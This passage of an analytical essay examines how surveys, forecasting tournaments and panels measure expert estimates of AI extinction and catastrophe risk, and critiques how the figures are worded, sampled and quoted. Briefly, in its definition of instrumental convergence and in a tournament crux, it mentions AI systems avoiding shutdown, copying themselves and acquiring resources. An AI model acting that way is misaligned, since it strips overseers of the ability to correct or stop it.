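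The team did combine categories for misuse, reporting that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Comparing that figure with the 3% means comparing four categories with one. Karanam is more careful and writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling future AI. Few people who mentioned misuse described a specific case, so nobody can tell how many were thinking of something like an engineered pandemic, which could count as extinction from AI in the AI Impacts survey.

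Even with perfect categories, the 3% would not measure how likely researchers think extinction is, because an open question that allows one answer mostly records what comes to mind first. A researcher who is certain that AI will spread misinformation and puts extinction at 5% could easily write "misinformation". The same result could come from a group in which all 3,718 people put the risk at 5%, or from one in which 97% put it at zero.

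The open-ended question is better for finding out what researchers would bring up themselves, for example if a parliamentary committee invited them to speak. The AI Impacts survey can't be used for this, because its questions mentioned extinction before respondents had a chance to raise it.

O'Donovan and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Their own data fit this poorly, since 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and 24% disagreed, although the survey did not define the term. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%). They were also keener on developing AI as quickly as possible and, as Tech Brew (2025) reported, more likely to see more benefits than risks. Presumably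 people who expect AI to become very powerful expect both more benefits and more risks.

For the same reason, the survey's finding that 87% of researchers think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks is weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is. Someone can accept a 5% chance of disaster for a large enough benefit. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and others, in which 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public.

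### The case against asking for predictions

The UCL team deliberately left out probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts treated its respondents as though they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a number hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. They also object that an organisation focused on existential risk chose the subject, which left no room for people who think about AI's dangers in other terms. They draw on sociological research on technology that found that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than people one step removed.

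The objection to privileged access is sound, but AI Impacts largely agrees with it. Grace and colleagues say that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting. The complaint about hidden disagreement is weaker, because answers to the extinction questions varied enormously, and this is hidden only when someone quotes the median alone. Open questions also leave out information, since the answers don't show how much more one worry matters to a respondent than another.

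The UCL survey also can't confirm that the people closest to AI are the most uncertain. The researchers it surveyed worry about many different things, but each of them could be quite sure of their own opinion. To test the claim, the team would have had to ask people how confident they were and compare those who build AI models with those who only use them.

### A broader definition of catastrophe

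Everyday worries can also appear in a survey of catastrophic risk if the organisers define catastrophe broadly enough. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds and can usually revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 risks. They judged that 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if current practice continues.

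"Catastrophic" here covered outcomes far less severe than the end of humanity, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so the result is less alarming than it sounds next to 5% with no time limit. When the experts assumed that practical safeguards were in place, they still put five of the risks above 10%. These were environmental harm; inequality and unemployment; dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; and the centralisation of power.

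For many laws, asking about the Delphi study's threshold is more useful than asking about extinction. The California bill SB 1047, for example, dealt with damage of at least $500 million, which is much closer to that threshold than to extinction. But if someone shortens the result to "experts see a more than 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2030", the audience may imagine extinction.

### Does concern come from knowledge?

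Severin Field, then on an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, suspected that experts disagreed so much when answering the same question because many sceptics did not know the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most invitations went to people with papers at the NeurIPS conference. Others went to about 100 PhD students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the same fellowship. About ten of the respondents worked on AI safety.

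Respondents rated how well they knew several concepts, including "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew it only by name. The abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" it, but at least 37% must have, so the abstract understates the experts' familiarity with the concept.

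People who knew the concept better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (a correlation of −0.23) or that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" (−0.30). Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but these correlations account for only about 5% and 9% of the variation in answers. Familiarity had almost no relationship (0.09) with agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

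Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. That's possible, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and people who join the field learn its opinions along with its vocabulary. Both effects would produce the same correlation even if the arguments were wrong. People who can explain the principles of homeopathy probably believe in it more than people who can't, just as people who understand how vaccines work probably trust them more, so a correlation between knowledge and belief doesn't show whether the belief is true.

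Respondents also rated their knowledge of Markov random fields, a fairly advanced statistical tool in machine learning. Those who reported knowing more tended to agree more strongly that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, with a correlation of 0.28. A sceptic could use this to argue that people fear AI because they don't know enough machine learning, but that conclusion would be as unjustified as the opposite one.

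The survey included one experiment, in which participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned short texts. Three of the texts warned about technology: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy and a scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was too small to establish an effect. This result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would worry if they knew the arguments, but it is weak evidence against it, because only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, and the texts took less than five minutes to read.

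The choice of statement also mattered a good deal. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both, since the shares add up to 120%. The two views are compatible, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. But a campaign group could quote one figure and a company the other, from the same respondents.

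### People who work on AI safety

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked people who were about to attend for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave at least 70%. Nobody gave less than 5%, the median among machine-learning researchers in 2023.

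The question doesn't mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war, pandemics and all other causes. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the effects of technological advancement, and gave nuclear war as the example. The question also combines extinction and disempowerment, and another respondent put extinction alone below 10%. Most of these people seem to be worried mainly about AI, but it would be wrong to summarize the result as "AI safety leaders see a 25% chance that AI kills everyone".

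AI safety researchers probably give higher estimates than other researchers in large part because people who already think the danger is great choose to work on safety. Someone who put the risk at one in a thousand would most likely work on something else, and would not be invited to the summit.

The choice of whom to survey can change the result a lot, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that only the last two of the five invented experts from earlier, who answered 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, go into AI safety. A survey of all five has a mean of 13.2% and a median of 5%, while a survey of only the two in AI safety has a mean and a median of 30%.

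The summit introduced further selection effects, because the organisers chose whom to invite and respondents chose whether to share their answers. One critic of the survey guessed that the guests represented only about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The critic also objected that attendees had received memos arguing for particular priorities. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading them. The memos matter less for the probabilities than for the survey's questions about which areas should get more resources.

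The safety leaders may still be right. People who study volcanoes probably worry about them more than other geologists do, but a town near a volcano should still consult them. Safety leaders may give high estimates because they have thought about the problem for years, because they were already inclined to, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to survey people before they enter the field and again several years later, including those who have left, because people who study the arguments and find them unconvincing tend to leave, and surveys of safety workers then miss them.

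Machine-learning researchers chose their work too, and anyone who thought that building advanced AI would probably kill everyone might have picked another career. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. It's hard to say whether that would raise or lower an estimate of extinction risk. These optimists expect AI to become powerful, and in the UCL survey, people who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk more often than others did.

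There may be no neutral group to ask, since almost everyone who knows enough about AI has made career choices that depend partly on what they expect from it. Asking people outside the field doesn't solve this problem if they volunteer. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave a median of about 50%, twice that of the safety leaders, although they were asked a different question. A legislator who sees an estimate from "experts" should find out what those people had to do, and probably had to believe, to be in the sample.

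### Preferences about speed

Sandle reported a November 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That survey asked what should happen, not how likely a catastrophe is. Answers to such questions depend on the options offered. In Field's survey, 42% wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon" and 7% never, while 28% wanted it soon and 23% as fast as possible. Respondents were therefore split almost evenly on whether they wanted AGI soon, but all but 7% wanted it at some point.

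People's policy preferences can also differ from what their risk estimates suggest. Someone who puts extinction at 2% may want to slow AI development because they consider 2% far too high for a risk to everyone alive. Someone who puts it at 20% may oppose a slowdown because they expect less careful developers to take the lead. Before a vote on a pause, it makes more sense to ask researchers whether they support it than to infer their position from their p(doom).

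### The same question put to language models

In November 2026, Kauk put the general AI Impacts question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%. Each model had to return a probability, a 90% interval, a short explanation and the most likely of four causes. Kauk repeated every query five times and averaged the results. The standard deviation of the human researchers' answers was five times that of the models' answers. Loss of control over AI was the cause given in 88% of the models' answers.

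Chatbots' answers are not independent judgements, as Kauk warns, because the models were trained on much of the same published opinion. A legislative aide who gets about 10% from each of three chatbots therefore does not have three separate confirmations of that figure. The question and its published answers may also have been in the training data. Developers then train the models further to respond in ways they consider acceptable, which probably also affects the models' answers on a subject like this.

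Averaging many estimates helps because individual errors cancel out, but they cancel much less when the estimates share the same errors. If *n* estimates are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. For 241 models, that is about two independent estimates if the correlation is 0.5, and fewer than ten even if it is 0.1. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it is unlikely to be small for models trained on the same articles.

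More expensive models, which are usually more capable, tended to give higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) to 13.2% at $16. Kauk considers whether the more expensive models might have some real knowledge of what AI can do, and says that the data don't show it. They may simply reproduce more of what people have written about the risk. Newer models also agreed with each other more closely than older ones did, which could come from shared training data.

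Kauk suggests checking whether the models' estimates stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. That would be a much better test than adding a few hundred more models, though filtering out every article, forum post and interview that mentions an estimate would be difficult.

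## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and later forecasting panels

Most people in the surveys above answered alone, in a few minutes, with no reward for accuracy. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and argued about them for four months. It paid bonuses for good forecasts and persuasive arguments.

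### How the tournament worked

In an ordinary forecasting tournament, people state probabilities, the organisers wait to see what happens, and the most accurate forecaster wins. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that this works badly for extinction, because feedback is slow and it's hard to find nearer events that would show whose forecasts are likely to be accurate.

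The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years. The experts applied to take part, and analysts classified them by their publications and work history. According to a passage quoted in reader comments on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity, so the experts' ties to it probably raised their estimates.

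Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of only experts or only superforecasters. Next, the institute combined these into mixed teams, where experts and superforecasters could argue with each other. Finally, each team read a summary of another team's arguments, and everyone could revise their forecasts one last time.

Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored for decades, so the institute also paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted what other participants would forecast. Those best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. That supports the lower estimates only if skill at predicting opinions carries over to predicting events decades away, and the institute was still testing whether it does.

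Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that with probabilities this low, it was hardly worth refining an answer for a little extra money or credibility. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, supports this. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If humanity survives, a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% scores 0.00001. That difference is so small that a single ordinary election question would affect a forecaster's total far more.

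### The results, and how little the debate changed them

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
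| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The experts' 3% is fairly close to the 5% in the AI Impacts surveys, especially since the tournament's question left out disempowerment.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Knowledge of AI can't explain that, since it has little bearing on whether a nuclear war would kill everyone. Some of the gap probably comes from different general views of how fragile civilisation is.

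Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, that the debate barely narrowed the gap between the two sides. They say this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing clues about the distant future, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, with little risk that events would ever prove them wrong. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

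The long-run forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because someone who honestly believes that AI becomes dangerous only once it is very powerful would make the same forecasts. Participants' overestimates of other people's concern are stronger evidence, since the discussion gave them a chance to correct the mistake. But the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts either, and an explanation based on confirmation bias should apply to both sides.

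The format may also have been to blame. In the comments on the announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting over a week for feedback and forgetting the details in the meantime. Another doubted that written comment threads were adequate for such a complex subject. According to a reader, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left fewer experts to persuade others.

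### Pairing sceptics with the concerned

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another attempt, in April and May 2023, with 22 people whom the institute chose because they disagreed about AI. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group, who were all experts, and 0.12% among the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters. Over eight weeks the two groups read each other's arguments, talked, and searched together for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

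Neither side moved much towards the other. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that learning the answer to a top crux would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if the two sides agreed about what had happened by 2030.

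The sceptics and the concerned group agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics' median probability of AI severely harming humanity within the next thousand years was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) took this to mean that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe. But the question also counted large falls in population and very low well-being as severe harm, and this broader definition explains part of the agreement. The rest suggests that many sceptics disagree more about when AI might cause a catastrophe than about whether it could. They expected change to be slow enough for people to notice and fix problems, and thought that predicting human extinction within a century requires unusually strong evidence.

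In an article reposted by Ethical Psychology, the journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information could not explain the disagreement, because if it did, hearing so much of the other side's case would have changed more minds. The persistent disagreement counts against Severin Field's suggestion that sceptics don't know the arguments. It is better evidence than Field's own experiment with short texts, because participants had weeks rather than minutes to consider the arguments. But they already held firm and opposite opinions, so the result may not apply to a legislator who has never thought about the question.

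### One in thirty million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians.

A follow-up survey of the same sample undermined that impression. The institute first showed respondents ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate was 600,000 times lower than in the earlier survey.

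In a population of eight billion, a 2% risk corresponds to 160 million expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 30 million to about 270. A government could justify a vast programme using the first figure, but with the second it might spend more on preventing falls from ladders than on reducing AI risk.

The lower answers may not reflect what respondents really believe. Both medians are close to the probability of the newborn becoming president, so the examples may have lowered the answers, just as a percentage box raises them. The experiment also changed the format and added the examples at the same time. One reader of the announcement suggested testing the two changes separately, by giving some people rare events in percentages and others common events in the "1 in X" form.

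An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, since most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That's plausible, and the superforecasters were willing to go below 1%, as their estimate was 0.38%. But as another commenter replied, even a much smaller effect could reduce the estimates a thousandfold.

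In a survey answered in whole percentages, the smallest possible answer above zero is 1%. Respondents who believe the risk is 1 in 1,000 and those who believe it is 1 in a million must both answer 0% or 1%, and if they choose 1%, they inflate the mean. Such a survey can distinguish an estimate of 5% from one of 50%, but it can't measure differences among low estimates, which a cost-benefit calculation may depend on. The simplest remedy is to randomly assign some respondents to answer in whole percentages and the rest in a format that allows smaller values. Readers can have more confidence in both medians if they are close, but neither should be used in a formula if they differ by a factor of 600,000.

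### A panel that answers every month

The tournament was a single event, and its AI forecasts date from just before the release of ChatGPT. In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is due to run for three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Because fewer than a quarter of them were computer scientists, a LEAP median does not represent the opinion of "AI researchers" as defined in the AI Impacts surveys.

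The panel forecasts benchmark scores, robotics, security and scientific discoveries, among other things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* adds company valuations, hiring and data centres. Anyone can score the forecasts on questions that a public record will settle, such as a benchmark score at the end of a year. If people might never agree on the answer, the institute asks what most of the panel will say. For example, forecasts of when AGI will exist are forecasts of when more than half of the panellists will agree that it does.

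The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers to that question from April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that costs at most five times as much as human labour and outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

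The 2050 date is easy to misquote because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. Multiplying the two medians (80% × 50%) gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall probability doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, since the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. Even so, a minister who hears "experts expect AGI by 2050" will think the panel is more confident than it is.

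The panel also rated AI's future importance higher than it had in 2025. The institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 means a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' mean rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, which brought it close to the experts'.

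In May and June 2026, LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Experts in the 2022 tournament put it at 12% by 2100. The two groups are very different, so the lower figure does not show that experts have become less worried. LEAP has many economists and policy staff, while the tournament drew heavily on people who already worked on catastrophic risk.

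In September 2026 the institute also began publishing forecasts by language models, on a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook. The median forecast of four leading models for the same kind of catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute compares the experts' 2% with Dario Amodei's 25%, which it describes as his estimate of human extinction. But Amodei told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which covers much more than extinction.

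Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. He adds that we still don't know how much of that skill carries over to other kinds of question, so the dashboard has the same problem as the superforecasters. Its forecasts of smaller disasters may be its most useful part. The economics columnist Harford (2026) notes in *The problem with P(doom)* that smaller losses of money or life can at least be observed, and that we might learn something from them about larger ones.

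### Who has forecast AI well

By 2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
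| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score.

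Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were more optimistic about technology in both fields, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

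Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress, partly using LEAP questions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd writes that it would have worked well to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen. This matters for reading LEAP because Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that nearly all of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the lab leaders' warnings.

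Forecasters made their largest errors on mathematics. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Todd, a member of the panel, gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution by AI agents to Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was a higher forecast than most of the panel's. The best models reached 94% that September.

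Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and has long argued that AI could soon become very powerful, so his ranking is less neutral than a tournament's. Forecasts from another survey were much more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median respondent expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were also fairly close on most other benchmarks, but they were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that they underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. They probably followed AI closely, and their record is a good reason to ask them about next year's benchmarks.

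The superforecasters have since adjusted their forecasts. In LEAP's 2026 survey, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. The objection that superforecasters expect AI to progress too slowly may therefore not apply to their more recent forecasts.

### From capabilities to extinction

The correlation between accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and estimates of long-term risk was close to zero for every risk the institute examined. The tournament's data therefore don't support treating the experts' 3% as more credible than the superforecasters' 0.38% because the experts were less wrong about AI progress. This is a limited test, since few of the 38 questions were about AI and a single surprise, the speed of progress, affected most of those. But if accurate forecasters leaned strongly one way, some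 sign of it should have appeared.

The estimates also depend on much more than the speed of AI progress. For AI to cause extinction by 2100, someone has to build a sufficiently powerful system, the system or its users have to attempt something lethal, and everyone else has to fail to stop it. Benchmarks test only the first of these conditions. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by estimating a 50% chance that powerful AI arrives and a 0.76% chance of extinction if it does. Becoming certain that powerful AI will arrive would raise the total only to 0.76%. The same change could raise the total from 0.38% to 3% only if the forecaster had initially put the chance of arrival below 13%.

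Faster progress may affect the later steps too, because it leaves less time for safety research and regulation. So a forecaster who underestimated AI progress has a reason to raise their own risk estimate, but not to adopt the estimate of someone who predicted the benchmarks correctly. That person may still be wrong about whether people could keep control of such a system.

Superforecasters' good record in geopolitics doesn't show that their low estimates of extinction risk are right either. They often do well by assuming that things will stay much as they are, but this assumption led them to underestimate progress on AI benchmarks. It may still work for extinction, since most predicted disasters don't happen, or it may fail for the same reason it did on benchmarks. Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, co-wrote *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), which says it is unclear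 how much superforecasting methods can improve judgements of rare, high-impact events.

Harford recalls a computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would buy it as mainframes or as laptops and games consoles. The company could have forecast total demand perfectly and still made the wrong machines. Similarly, people could forecast benchmark scores correctly and still prepare for the wrong disasters.

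### Use by governments and funders

Government use of these forecasts is harder to document than press coverage. Ezra Karger, who leads the institute's research, is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, but his job doesn't mean the bank endorses or uses the forecasts. The think-tank staff on the LEAP panel may advise officials, but they serve on it as forecasters, so their membership doesn't show that officials use the results. The institute's separate study of biological risk is more directly relevant to policy because it asked about particular safeguards.

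The clearest use of the tournament by a funder concerns pandemics. In 2023 Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, wrote *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks*, which examines whether speeding up science is worth it if some discoveries make engineered pandemics easier. He put both groups' forecasts into an economic model. The benefits of faster science clearly outweighed the danger under the superforecasters' low probability that such a pandemic would end civilisation, but under the experts' higher probability, the answer depended on how much a reader values the distant future. The tournament's four months of debate had barely narrowed the gap between the groups, so a funder who wanted a single answer had to choose which group to believe.

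## Surveys commissioned to advise decision-makers

AI Impacts designed its survey to find out what researchers think, so officials who cite the answers are limited to the questions it chose. Three other surveys were designed around what a government, a company or an international body might need to know. One covered harms in the next 18 months, another covered epidemics under stated assumptions, and the third covered how much risk is worth taking.

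### The United Nations' risk pulse check

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI, with members from governments, companies, universities and civil society, to recommend how countries should govern AI together. In May 2024 the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy ran a poll to show the body what experts around the world thought. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), includes the results from 348 experts in 68 countries.

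In the poll, called the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, respondents rated how concerned they were that harms from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" in the next 18 months. On a scale from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), 71% chose 4 or 5. Respondents then rated 14 kinds of harm on the same scale. Damage to the integrity of information ranked highest, with 78% choosing 4 or 5, followed by governments' use of AI in war (75%) and unequal control over the technology (74%). Unintended autonomous actions by AI, including loss of human control, ranked second to last, at 42%.

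"Concern" combines how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how much the respondent cares about the victims, so these percentages aren't probabilities, and the answers behind them can't be used in a cost-benefit calculation. Someone certain that deepfakes will become slightly more common might choose 4, and so might someone who sees a 1% chance that AI starts a war.

The short time span also lowers the ranking of the worst outcomes. An expert who feared losing control of AI in 2035 had no reason to report concern about a period that ended in November 2025. The 42% therefore doesn't show that most experts dismissed the risk, and it is arguably high for such a short period.

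The envoy's office invited people from its own network and the advisory body's, then invited others whom respondents recommended, especially from regions that often have little say in debates about AI. The report calls the result a "strong, balanced global sample". It was more balanced than the AI Impacts surveys. About half of the respondents were nationals of countries outside the UN's group of Western states, and 45% were women. But the report doesn't give the number of invitations, so readers can't calculate a response rate. People who already know the UN's AI officials are also probably more likely than others to think that AI needs international attention.

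The advisory body was fairly careful with the results, describing them as a snapshot of perceptions and printing the full range of answers. It took them as a sign of urgency, and quoted the 74% who expected AI development to speed up as evidence that regulators would struggle to keep pace. It used the poll mainly to argue for including more countries. The body wrote that answers varied by region and gender, so a narrow group could miss the concerns of much of humanity. It linked this argument to its first two recommendations, an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue.

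Non-Western respondents were more concerned than Western respondents about 12 of the 14 harms, but the two groups' averages never differed by more than 0.35 points on the five-point scale. One of the largest gaps was on unintended autonomous actions, where the non-Western average was 3.28 and the Western average was 2.95. The poll does not support the common view that losing control of AI is mainly a worry in rich countries.

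One of the report's findings rests on fewer people than its wording suggests. The report says that one in six of those who were very concerned about unintended harms expected AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025. Only 16% of respondents were very concerned about autonomous actions, so one in six of them is about ten people. Four pages later, the report calls them "some experts". They turned out to be right about agents.

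The poll helped to illustrate a case that the advisory body was already making, but it probably changed little in the recommendations. The list of 14 harms came from a classification in the body's interim report, and the United Nations counts more than 2,000 participants in the wider consultations. The UN has since created a scientific panel of 40 experts. Digital Watch's *Guterres convenes global UN panel of 40 experts to assess AI risks* reports that the Secretary-General told the panel it does not "start from zero", pointing to the advisory body's work.

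### Asking "what if" about epidemics

Regulators deciding which AI models to restrict need more specific answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of whether language models could help people cause an epidemic. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories, think-tank researchers and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. According to a TIME article reposted by Wish Pittsburgh, the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025.

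Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then answered conditional questions, estimating the same probability under various assumptions about what AI could do and how companies and governments responded.

| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
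| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their models' weights private and stop users from bypassing the models' restrictions, and major economies would require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. The baseline for the 0.4% figure is 1.25%, so it would be wrong to report that safeguards cut the risk "from 1.5% to 0.4%".

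The baseline of 0.3% is not much use to a regulator, because it combines two judgements: how dangerous a capability would be and how soon it will arrive. Let *p* be the probability that AI matches the virologists by early 2026, the date the question specified, and let *r* be the risk of an epidemic if it doesn't. Then

0.3% = *p* × 1.5% + (1 − *p*) × *r*.

Even if *r* were zero, *p* could be at most 20%, so an expert who gave both median answers must have thought the capability unlikely to arrive that soon. If it does arrive, the 0.3% estimate is immediately out of date, but the 1.5% estimate may still hold. A regulator can decide in advance how to respond when a model reaches a certain test result, which is also how AI companies' own capability thresholds are meant to work.

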